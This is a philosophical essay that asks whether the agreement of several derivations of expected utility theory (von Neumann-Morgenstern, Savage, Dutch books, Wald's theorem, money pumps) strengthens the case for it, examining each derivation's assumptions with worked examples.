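# Whether the agreement of separate derivations strengthens the case for expected utility

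## Expected utility and the argument from agreement

According to expected utility theory, an agent choosing between options with uncertain results should assign a number to how much it wants each possible result, weight each number by the result's probability, and prefer the option with the largest total. Most decision theorists treat this as the standard theory of rational choice. They have derived all or part of it from a surprising variety of starting points, including rules for consistent preference, the principle that one should not accept bets that are certain to lose, and the theory of statistical decisions. Some defenders think this agreement is a reason to accept the theory. A sceptic can reply that the derivations agree because they share premises, in which case additional derivations add little support.

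### Preferences, probabilities and utilities

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent (usually a person) prefers tea to coffee when it judges tea more desirable, and is indifferent when it judges them equally desirable. Many economists use "prefers" to mean only a disposition to choose tea, whatever the agent thinks of it.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates the standard vocabulary for choice under uncertainty. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walker's *acts* are taking it and leaving it at home. The *states* are rain and no rain, ways the world may be that the walker cannot control. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, which is what the walker ends up with. The walker also has a *probability* for each state, a number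 from 0 to 1 that here measures confidence, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how much the walker wants it.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

The expected utility (EU) of an act $A$ is the sum

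$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, u(A(s)),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $A(s)$ is the outcome of the act in that state, and $u$ gives its utility. (In this form the formula assumes that carrying an umbrella does not make rain more or less likely.) Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. EU theory, the norm of ranking options by this sum, tells the walker to take it.

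The utilities have to represent more than a ranking. Suppose the walker assigns 2 to getting wet, 4 to being dry but encumbered and 8 to being dry with free hands. The order of the three outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the theory now recommends leaving it. Only the sizes of the gaps between the utilities have changed, and it is fair to ask where those sizes come from.

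Utility is usually measured with lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. For this walker, leaving the umbrella is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of a soaking and a 0.4 chance of free hands. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure utility by finding the lottery that an agent thinks exactly as good as some sure thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The endpoints are arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0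 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. This procedure assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the claim that needs an argument.

Utility in this sense is not money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a poor man could sensibly refuse, because the same sums affect them very differently. The theory also doesn't require selfishness, since an agent may assign its highest utility to someone else's good.

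The last notion, dominance, needs no probabilities. An option is *dominated* when it is worse than an available alternative in at least one state and better in none. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to the subject by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a small example. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than if she had not traded. If she wants apples at all, her series of trades is dominated, however she values apples against oranges.

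Hardly anyone defends dominated choices, but EU theory requires much more than avoiding them. Neither of the walker's acts is dominated, since the umbrella is better in rain and free hands are better in the dry. A cautious walker who always picks the act with the best worst case will take the umbrella on both sets of numbers, and by the standard of EU theory, that is a mistake on the second set.

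### Why the norm needs an argument

EU theory can be a claim about how people do choose or about how they ought to choose. As a description, it fails in well-known cases. In one, which Yudkowsky adapts from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times that of $5 million. Doubling both sides of the second comparison shows that it implies the opposite, so no utilities fit both preferences. A defender of EU theory as a norm can accept this and hold that people who choose this way are making an error, but that reply depends on how good the case for the norm is.

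The norm can be hard to accept. In *On expected utility*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) considers a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand. If every life counts the same, the gamble saves ten lives in expectation and the sure thing saves one, so EU theory favors the gamble, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

The quick defence appeals to the long run. Someone who takes the gamble many times, with an independent draw each time, will almost certainly save about ten times as many people as someone who never takes it. Carlsmith thinks this defence is not good enough, and it is hard to disagree. Some choices, such as choosing a career, come up only once or a handful of times. The draws may also not be independent. Suppose the thousand live only if seven particular digits of pi are all odd, which has a chance of roughly 0.8%.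 If any of those digits is even, the gamble fails every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even with independent draws, the laws of large numbers make a good average only highly probable, so the defence relies on probability to explain why probability should guide choice.

A derivation here is any argument that starts from premises about preference, betting or choice and ends at EU theory or a part of it. It usually supports an "as if" claim, that a rational agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it ever calculates it. Carlsmith answers the objection that this claim is empty because even a rock behaves as if all it wanted were to sit there. On Carlsmith's account, it is hard to say which preferences a thing has, if any, but much easier to tell whether given preferences fit EU theory, and often they don't. For example, no assignment of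 utilities can represent a preference for puppies over flowers, flowers over mud, and mud over puppies.

Many of the derivations rest on a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity, such as expected utility. The theorem alone does not establish what anyone ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deriving a norm from it requires two further premises. The first is that the axioms are demands of rationality. The second is that an agent who *can* be described by certain probabilities and utilities really has them. This second premise is contentious because the same preferences also fit other descriptions, on which the agent does not maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that representation theorems cannot justify the norm, and anyone who disagrees has to defend the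 added premises.

### Five derivations and what people make of their agreement

Five derivations come up most often.

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences among lotteries are orderly in certain ways ranks those lotteries by the expectation of some utility function.
- Leonard Savage, in 1954, did without ready-made probabilities and extracted both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts.
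- The Dutch book argument shows that someone whose betting prices break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.
- Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts from given utilities and shows, roughly, that any undominated way of acting on one's observations maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.
- In a money pump, an agent whose preferences break the rules of EU theory makes a sequence of choices, each in line with those preferences, and ends up paying for what it could have kept for free.

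Other derivations could be added to the list. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from conditions on judgments of plausibility. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) derives expected utility maximisation from reflective stability, which roughly means that an agent is content, on reflection, with its own way of choosing.

The *convergence argument* holds that EU theory gains support because many different derivations lead to it. Yudkowsky states it most boldly. He writes that "all roads lead to Rome", referring to a family of results that he calls coherence theorems. On his account, each theorem shows that if an agent is not defeating its own purposes in some particular way, then its behaviour fits some particular part of EU theory. He later describes "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and claims that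 no other structure, including expected utility's academic competitors, has a comparable family of theorems behind it.

His essay relies on this agreement. When he reaches the Dutch book argument, he concedes that its set-up is odd, since no sensible bookmaker buys and sells bets at the same price. Instead of defending the set-up, he asks the reader to consider the argument "in the company of all the other coherence theorems", so that results with better premises make up for its weaknesses. Whether they can is a central question. If a second theorem supplies what the first lacks, the two together may make one complete argument, which is useful but is not the same as two arguments for the same conclusion.

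He acknowledges in a footnote that nothing in the essay is strictly a coherence theorem, only intuitive reasoning that such theorems ought to exist. He cites Wald's theorem for the claim that one must multiply utilities by probabilities, but admits that he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration.

Yudkowsky uses the conclusion both as advice and as a forecast about advanced AI. His advice is that expected utility is, for now, the one obvious candidate for anyone who wants a quantitative framework for checking their own decisions. His forecast is that a very capable machine may still waste effort going in circles, but if people cannot see it doing so, it will look to them, at least approximately, like an agent with consistent probabilities and utilities. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his introduction, states the further assumption that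 whatever process made the machine so capable must already have removed the self-defeating behaviour that people could notice. Even if the forecast is right, it is weak evidence about how anyone should choose, because it only describes how a machine looks to observers who cannot see its mistakes.

Carlsmith is more cautious. He too thinks that the strongest case for EU theory comes from "a cluster of related theorems", and he finds them collectively "pretty compelling", though he does not try to settle how much support they give. He goes through the theorems one at a time and identifies the weaknesses of each. Wald's theorem assumes a utility function from the start, and in a rich enough set of possible worlds almost any silly act is undominated, because in some world a god rewards it. He still counts the theorem as a further point in favour. Cox's theorem avoids the objection that one can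 refuse to bet with the bookmaker, but it faces the objection that it gives no reason to care about its conditions. So the derivations have different weak points. If that holds generally, an objection that defeats one may not affect the others, and each will give *separate support*, meaning support that would remain if another derivation failed.

Others who know the same theorems prefer to rank them. In *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski agrees that people have justified Bayesian thinking (the use of probabilities and expected utilities) in many ways, but he sees a serious flaw in both Dutch books and money pumps, because they constrain an agent's real decisions by what would happen to it in hypothetical games of exploitation. He relies on Wald's theorem instead because he thinks it is the better argument. On this approach the number of derivations hardly matters, and a reader who came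 to share his doubts about those two arguments would lose nothing by dropping them.

### The argument in premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith writes the convergence argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction has four premises.

1. There are many derivations of EU theory.
2. They reach the same conclusion.
3. The premises of each derivation are credible separately, on grounds that do not depend on the other derivations or on a prior liking for EU theory.
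4. No rival theory has a comparable set of derivations.

Therefore the agreement of the derivations makes EU theory more credible as a norm than any one of them would by itself.

Yudkowsky asserts the first, second and fourth of these more or less outright. Carlsmith's way of assessing each theorem comes closest to the third. All of them need testing, and there are reasons to doubt each one.

In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Wolfgang Schwarz presents the money-pump argument as starting from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and adding that violating their axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss. If so, the money-pump argument and the von Neumann-Morgenstern derivation share a theorem, and a flaw in its axioms or set-up could affect both.

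The derivations also may not reach the same conclusion. The Dutch book argument derives probabilities but not utilities, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given and derives utilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the results usually called coherence theorems shows that an agent who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

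Whether the axioms are credible independently of EU theory is the hardest thing to check, because someone who already believes the theory will tend to find them attractive. Richard Jeffrey, who developed one of the many versions of the theory, was unusually frank about one of his axioms. He wrote that "The axiom is there because we need it", and justified it by the plausibility of the result he meant to deduce. An axiom justified this way gives that result no independent support.

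Carlsmith says that he knows of no rival to expected utility (EU) theory that is as attractive, but that he has not looked closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls EU theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four kinds of problem that have produced alternatives, from infinite values to aversion to risk. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) uses the convergence argument against EU theory. Several research programmes, with different people and motives, gave up the same axiom of the theory, and the essay takes their agreement as a sign that the axiom is too strong.

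## What each derivation assumes and what it proves

The convergence argument depends on the derivations reaching the same conclusion. The theorems differ a good deal in what they assume and what they prove, though one-line summaries make their conclusions look the same.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern

The agent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem already knows the probability of every outcome of every lottery on offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these probabilities as objective chances, as opposed to degrees of belief. A roulette wheel is the usual picture. Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes, so let $\lambda L + (1-\lambda)N$ stand for a chance $\lambda$ of playing lottery $L$ and otherwise playing lottery $N$. Sarin and Wakker (1996), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, use a version of the axioms that comes to this:

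- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $L$ is at least as good as $M$, and $M$ at least as good as $N$, then $L$ is at least as good as $N$.
- Independence: if the agent prefers $L$ to $M$, it also prefers $\lambda L + (1-\lambda)N$ to $\lambda M + (1-\lambda)N$, for any lottery $N$ and any $\lambda$ above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

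By the theorem, an agent's preferences among lotteries with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L \succsim M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x M(x)\,u(x).$$

Here $\succsim$ means "at least as good as" by the agent's lights, and $L(x)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $x$.

The traveller who ranks Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam shows how the axioms do this. Continuity, with the other axioms, guarantees that some chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) is exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. For this traveller it was 3/4. Now suppose the traveller is offered a 40% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise. The axioms allow us to replace Bangkok with the lottery that is just as good, which turns the offer into a 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% chance of Cardiff. The traveller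 must therefore prefer it to a 25% chance of Cardiff. Any lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to a single chance of Cardiff, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility on the scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

Only the endpoints of that scale are arbitrary. If $u$ represents the agent's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, and no other function does. It therefore makes no sense to say that one city is twice as good as another.

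One half of the "if and only if" is easy to prove, since anyone who ranks lotteries by a weighted sum satisfies the axioms. Together, the two halves show that the four axioms and EU theory are equivalent when the chances are known. Nobody can consistently accept all the axioms and reject the theory, and a person who finds what EU theory implies about some gamble incredible therefore has a reason to doubt at least one axiom.

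Critics usually doubt independence. In Allais's example, the gambles with 45% and 50% chances are the 90% gamble and the sure million, each mixed with an even chance of nothing, so independence forbids the common pattern of choices. Continuity attracts less attention because it looks technical. It rules out an agent who prefers $10 to $5 and $5 to death, but who would never exchange the $5 for a gamble between $10 and death, however small the chance of death. Such an agent may be overcautious but is not obviously irrational. Continuity keeps utility on a single scale of ordinary numbers. It is therefore a *structural axiom*, one that makes the mathematics work without stating a clear demand of rationality.

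### Savage

Savage's theorem covers cases where the probabilities are not given, such as whether it will rain on the walker with the umbrella. It starts with a set of states, a set of outcomes and the agent's preferences among acts, and assumes no numerical probabilities or utilities. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) formally states the first six of his seven postulates. In plain words, the seven are these.

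| Postulate | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences among acts are complete and transitive. | demand of rationality, though completeness is disputed |
| P2 | States in which two acts give the same outcome do not affect the choice between them (the sure-thing principle). | demand of rationality |
| P3 | Replacing an outcome by a better one, in any event the agent does not dismiss as negligible, makes the act better. | demand of rationality |
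| P4 | An agent who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another keeps that preference when the prize changes. | demand of rationality |
| P5 | The agent prefers some outcome to some other. | structural |
| P6 | If one act is better than another, the states divide into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them, to anything at all, does not reverse the preference. | structural |
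| P7 | An act at least as good as every outcome that a second act might yield is at least as good as the second act, and likewise with "worse". | structural; matters only for acts with infinitely many outcomes |

P5 is structural because an agent that cares about nothing has made no mistake. It merely gives the theorem nothing to measure.

Savage constructs probability first. If the walker would rather receive $100 in the event of rain than in the event of snow, Savage counts rain as more likely than snow for that walker. P4 ensures that this ranking does not depend on the prize. P2 ensures that if rain is more likely than snow, then "rain or fog" is more likely than "snow or fog", provided that no two of the three can occur together.

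P6 is needed to turn these comparisons into numerical probabilities. Suppose the walker also regards all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses as equally likely. The walker would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of those results, but would rather bet on 615 of them than on rain. The probability of rain must then lie between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, which is 0.60 to two decimal places. More tosses narrow this range, and P6 guarantees that there are always enough small events to keep narrowing it.

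Once events have probabilities, every act amounts to a lottery. Savage could then show that preferences among these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and their theorem supplied the utilities. The agent therefore ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point. Savage thus derives all of EU theory from preferences alone, which none of the other four derivations does.

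Savage's proof goes through von Neumann and Morgenstern, but his result can be proved without them. Abdellaoui and Wakker give a shorter proof that builds utilities directly. They also replace P6 with two weaker conditions. One forbids an infinite series of mutually exclusive events that are all equally likely and not negligible. The other, solvability, applies when improving an act's outcome throughout some event would make the act preferred to another. It requires that making the same improvement on some part of the event would leave the two acts equally preferred.

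Their improvement matters because P6 rules out some agents who maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent is uncertain only about one roll of a fair die, and prefers $1 if the die shows 1, 2 or 3 to $1 if it shows 4 or 5. P6 requires that the states can be divided so finely that adding a $1,000 prize to the second bet in any one part would still leave the first bet preferred. No such division exists, because the smallest possible part is one face of the die, which has a probability of 1/6. The agent therefore violates P6 because there are too few states, even though its preferences conform to EU theory.

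### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing the danger of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made it central to his account of probability. In the form discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the agent must name, for each proposition, a price at which it is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. The theorem is that if these prices break the laws of probability, someone can make a Dutch book against the agent using its own prices.

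The laws are that no probability is negative, that a proposition certain to be true has probability 1, and that the probabilities of two incompatible propositions add up to the probability that one or the other is true. Suppose a football supporter breaks the third law by pricing a ticket on "our team wins" at 40 cents, one on "the match is a draw" at 30 cents, and one on "our team wins or draws" at 60 cents. Additivity requires the last price to be 70 cents. A bookmaker sells the supporter the first two tickets and buys the third.

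| Result | Win ticket, bought at 40¢ | Draw ticket, bought at 30¢ | Win-or-draw ticket, sold at 60¢ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +60¢ | −30¢ | −40¢ | −10¢ |
| Draw | −40¢ | +70¢ | −40¢ | −10¢ |
| Defeat | −40¢ | −30¢ | +60¢ | −10¢ |

The supporter loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the third price had been 80 cents, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of each bet, with the same result. Violations of the other two laws are simpler to exploit. An agent that values a ticket at 90 cents when the ticket is certain to win will sell it for that price and then have to pay out a dollar.

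John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices satisfy the laws of probability. The Dutch book argument needs this result, because avoiding a guaranteed loss is a reason to obey the laws only if people who obey them are not exposed to it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the result depends on restricting the bets, because other Dutch books exist against agents who obey the basic laws but violate further principles, such as those on how to revise beliefs.

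The argument relies heavily on the requirement of one price for both buying and selling a ticket, which real bettors do not meet. Suppose the supporter will pay at most 35 cents for the win ticket and sell it for no less than 45. The corresponding prices are 25 and 35 for the draw, and 60 and 65 for "wins or draws". The bookmaker's scheme then fails, because the two single tickets cost the supporter at most 60 cents and the combined ticket brings in at least 65. These prices determine only a range of probabilities for a win, yet they expose the supporter to no guaranteed loss. Requiring one price means requiring the agent to be able to compare every ticket with every sum of money, which is a form of completeness.

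The argument also assumes, less obviously, that an agent will find each fair bet acceptable, even when it already holds the others. A bet is fair if its expected value is zero by the agent's own prices, and all three of the bookmaker's bets are fair to the supporter in this sense. For the win ticket, the calculation is 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0. This assumption already applies a small piece of EU theory to money. It is only plausible if an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent whether the agent is winning or losing, which is why the stakes have to be small. Carlsmith objects on these grounds that the argument starts from the way of thinking it should be leading up to. The bets could pay in units of utility instead, but then the agent needs a measure of utility before the argument can begin.

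The conclusion is directly about prices, so the argument still has to connect prices with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an agent who must price a bet that pays a dollar if a certain statement is true. The statement is a logical truth, but the agent cannot tell. Any price under a dollar allows a sure loss, yet middling confidence may still be reasonable on the evidence. A second objection is that the supporter's faulty prices would have guaranteed a gain of 10 cents if the bookmaker had chosen the opposite sides. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who has pressed this objection, also offers a repair, which is to assume that agents accept bets they regard as favourable as well as those they regard as exactly fair.

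Even if these problems can all be fixed, the argument gives the supporter no utilities for winning and losing, and no rule for choosing between, say, going to the match and staying at home.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald considered statisticians who must act on data without knowing the true value of some quantity, such as the share of faulty items in a delivery. A rule for acting on the data has a *risk* at each possible value, which is the rule's expected loss if that value is the true one. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible values before any data arrive. A rule is a *Bayes solution* if it minimizes the average risk, weighted by a given prior. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), Wald proved that, under some weak conditions, for every rule that is not a Bayes solution there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no greater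 at any value.

It follows that every undominated rule is a Bayes solution. By Wald's result, for any undominated rule there is a Bayes solution that is never worse. Because the rule is undominated, that solution is never better either. The two therefore have the same risk everywhere, and so the same average risk, which makes the rule a Bayes solution too.

Carlsmith gives a simpler example that uses utilities instead of losses. A farmer values each apple at 1 and each carrot at 0. The farmer is standing in front of an empty field that could be on either of two farms and looks the same on both. On the normal farm, planting apples yields 10 apples and planting carrots yields 10 carrots. On the weird farm, planting apples yields 5 carrots and planting carrots yields 5 apples.

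| Policy | Utility on the normal farm | Utility on the weird farm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 5 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing is dominated, and so is tossing a coin between planting apples and doing nothing. That coin toss gives 5 and 0, whereas a coin toss between the two crops gives 5 and 2.5. The undominated policies are planting apples, planting carrots and every way of randomising between them. In line with the theorem, each of these maximises expected utility for some prior. Planting apples does so if the normal farm has a probability of at least 1/3, and planting carrots does so if that probability is at most 1/3. At exactly 1/3, both crops and every mixture of them have an expected utility of 10/3. The general proof uses a flat boundary to separate the available results from those that would be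 improvements, and the slope of that boundary gives the prior.

That prior can be unrelated to the farmer's actual beliefs. Carlsmith considers a farmer who is 99% sure of being on the normal farm, so that planting apples has an expected utility of 9.9 and planting carrots has 0.05. Planting carrots is still undominated, because no other policy does as well on the weird farm. A farmer who plants them can be *described* as maximising expected utility for someone who strongly suspects that the farm is weird. So Wald's theorem shows only that any undominated policy could be the choice of some expected utility maximiser. It does not show that agents who already have probabilities and utilities should maximise expected utility with them.

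The theorem rules out more when one policy covers several decisions. Suppose the farmer has a second field, where planting apples yields 10 apples if the farm is normal, planting carrots yields 10 apples if it is weird, and each yields none otherwise. The farmer plants carrots in the first field and apples in the second. Neither choice is dominated on its own, but together they yield 10 apples if the farm is normal and 5 if it is weird, whereas swapping the crops would yield 10 in either case. The pair is dominated because no single prior fits both choices. Planting carrots in the first field makes sense only if the probability that the farm is normal is at most 1/3, and planting apples in the second only if it is at least 1/2. Wald's theorem therefore constrains the farmer's choices as a whole, but it still allows any prior.

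With finitely many states, observations and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. With infinitely many actions, an undominated policy may be optimal only for a prior that gives some state a probability of zero. Suppose the farmer may devote any share $t$ of the first field to carrots, and that the harvest is $10 - 10t^2$ apples on the normal farm and $5t$ on the weird one. Planting no carrots is undominated, since any carrots at all reduce the normal harvest. But a share of 0.01 reduces the normal harvest by only a thousandth of an apple and adds a twentieth of an apple to the weird one. However small the weird farm's probability, as long as it is positive, some small enough share of carrots is worth planting. Planting none therefore maximises expected utility only for a prior that gives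 the weird farm probability zero.

Allowing zero probabilities breaks the other half of the equivalence. If one policy is worse than another only on the weird farm, an agent that gives that farm zero probability is indifferent between them, so it may choose the dominated policy while maximising expected utility. In still larger problems, some undominated rules are not Bayes solutions for any ordinary prior. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the equivalence by also allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A rule is then undominated if and only if it is the best of the ordinary rules for a prior that gives every state some positive weight, perhaps an infinitesimal one. The farmer who plants no carrots follows such a rule, because if the weird farm has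 an infinitesimal probability, planting any ordinary share of carrots lowers expected utility.

Wald's theorem takes utilities as given and also assumes that expected utility is the right way to value chances within each state. The coin-tossing farmer, for example, never harvests 5 apples on the normal farm. The utility of 5 assigned there is the expected utility of an even chance of 10 or 0. The theorem uses dominance only to extend this method across states.

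### Money pumps

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens in 1955 with a dean who has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. A candidate who holds A prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a little less pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. The dean offers to replace A with C for $20, then C with B for $20, and then B with A for $20. The candidate accepts each offer and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

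A candidate who knew which offers were coming would avoid this. At the third offer, the candidate would pay to swap B for A, so accepting the second offer would lead back to A at a cost. Since the candidate prefers C even to A for free, the sensible choice is to keep C and refuse the second offer, having paid one fee for something the candidate wanted more.

Gustafsson describes a better trap, in which the dean announces all his offers in advance. He will first offer to end the matter for $20, with the candidate keeping A. If the candidate refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if the candidate refuses again, C in exchange for A. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer, the candidate would choose C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would choose B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending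 up with B. The candidate prefers A to B by more than $20, and so pays. But the candidate could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

The argument needs several premises besides the cycle. Every preference must be strong enough to be worth some small payment. The candidate must be able to predict later choices, at least as long as the choices so far have been rational. The argument also assumes *tree consequentialism* (Gustafsson calls it decision-tree separability), the principle that choice at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen from there. Without it, the candidate could refuse C at the last offer because of an earlier resolution to keep A. It must also be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Finally, preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation must count as irrational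 in every situation, so it doesn't matter that such deans are rare.

It follows that rational preferences contain no cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Suppose someone cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. If taste is all that matters, they prefer three lumps to one but are indifferent between one and two and between two and three. These preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle, so the dean's method does not work on them directly. Gustafsson instead extends the argument to them by using gambles in which a fair draw with three results decides how many lumps the drinker gets.

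| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second gamble | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third gamble | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble is better than the second if the result is 1, and the drinker is indifferent between them otherwise. A drinker who avoids dominated gambles must therefore prefer the first to the second. For the same reason, the drinker must prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, so a money pump can exploit them.

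Further money pumps target gaps in preference and violations of the independence axiom. Each is an argument for a single axiom, and the later arguments rely on the earlier ones. Gustafsson's case for transitivity assumes completeness, and the case for the version of independence that EU theory needs assumes both. *Money pumping* similarly shows that, for preferences that already satisfy the other axioms, immunity to a certain weak kind of money pump is equivalent to independence. For continuity, however, Gustafsson has only an argument that is almost a money pump.

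Expected utility does not appear in any of the money pumps. Even if they all succeed, the last step in deriving it is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as given.

### What the derivations take from one another

Setting out the inputs and outputs together shows how little the five conclusions have in common.

| Derivation | Takes as given | Requires | Delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
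| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | the chances in every lottery | four axioms on preferences among lotteries | utilities; a ranking of lotteries by expected utility |
| Savage | states, outcomes and all the acts that combine them | P1 to P7 | probabilities and utilities; a ranking of acts by expected utility |
| Dutch book | bets whose payoffs measure value; one price per bet | no guaranteed loss | prices that obey the laws of probability |
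| Wald | utilities; expected utility for the chances within each state | an undominated policy | some prior for which the policy maximises expected utility |
| Money pumps | the chances in every lottery; foresight; tree consequentialism | no paying for what one could keep for free | separate arguments for axioms; EU theory only with continuity and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem |

The walker with the umbrella can't apply Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without a probability of rain. The Dutch book argument could supply one if the bets paid in units of value, and the theorem could supply those units. But each derivation presupposes what the other provides, so combining them would be circular unless the probabilities or the units could be obtained another way.

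In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann derived an agent's probabilities for horse races by comparing bets on horses with bets on a roulette wheel, whose chances nobody disputes. In Sarin and Wakker's simpler version, the first assumption is that the agent's preferences among roulette lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which gives utilities. The agent's probability that a certain horse will win is then the roulette chance at which the agent is indifferent between betting on the wheel and betting on the horse. A further axiom makes these probabilities add up. If a bet on one horse is as good as a bet on one section of the wheel, and a bet on a second horse is as good as a bet on another section, then a bet on either horse must be as good as a bet on both sections together.

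This last axiom has the same role as the Dutch book argument, and people do violate it. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Such a person might treat bets on black and on yellow as each equivalent to a 1/4 chance on the wheel, but a bet on "black or yellow" as equivalent to a 2/3 chance, when the axiom requires 1/2.

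Sarin and Wakker point out that an agent with utilities and well-behaved probabilities might still value acts in some way other than by their expected utility. Suppose the walker values roulette lotteries by their expected utility and is exactly as willing to bet on rain as on a 60% section of the wheel. The walker could still choose between taking and leaving the umbrella by looking only at the worst case. To rule this out, Sarin and Wakker add an axiom that an act is exactly as good as the roulette lottery that gives each prize the same probability as the act does. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor the Dutch book argument provides this step, so the two together don't make a complete case for EU theory.

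Money pumps come at the start of the same chain, as reasons to accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Wald's theorem comes after the utilities and uses dominance to reach a prior in a different way. Savage's theorem is the only one of the five that replaces the whole chain.

This counts against the premise that the derivations all reach the same conclusion. The Dutch book argument derives the laws of probability, so it does not confirm von Neumann and Morgenstern's result about utility. If it failed, their theorem would be no weaker for gambles with known probabilities, such as roulette, but anyone relying on the chain could no longer extend the result to events such as rain, whose probabilities are not given. On a strict count, the five derivations contain two routes to the whole theory, Savage's and the chain, and the chain needs an extra axiom to connect its steps.

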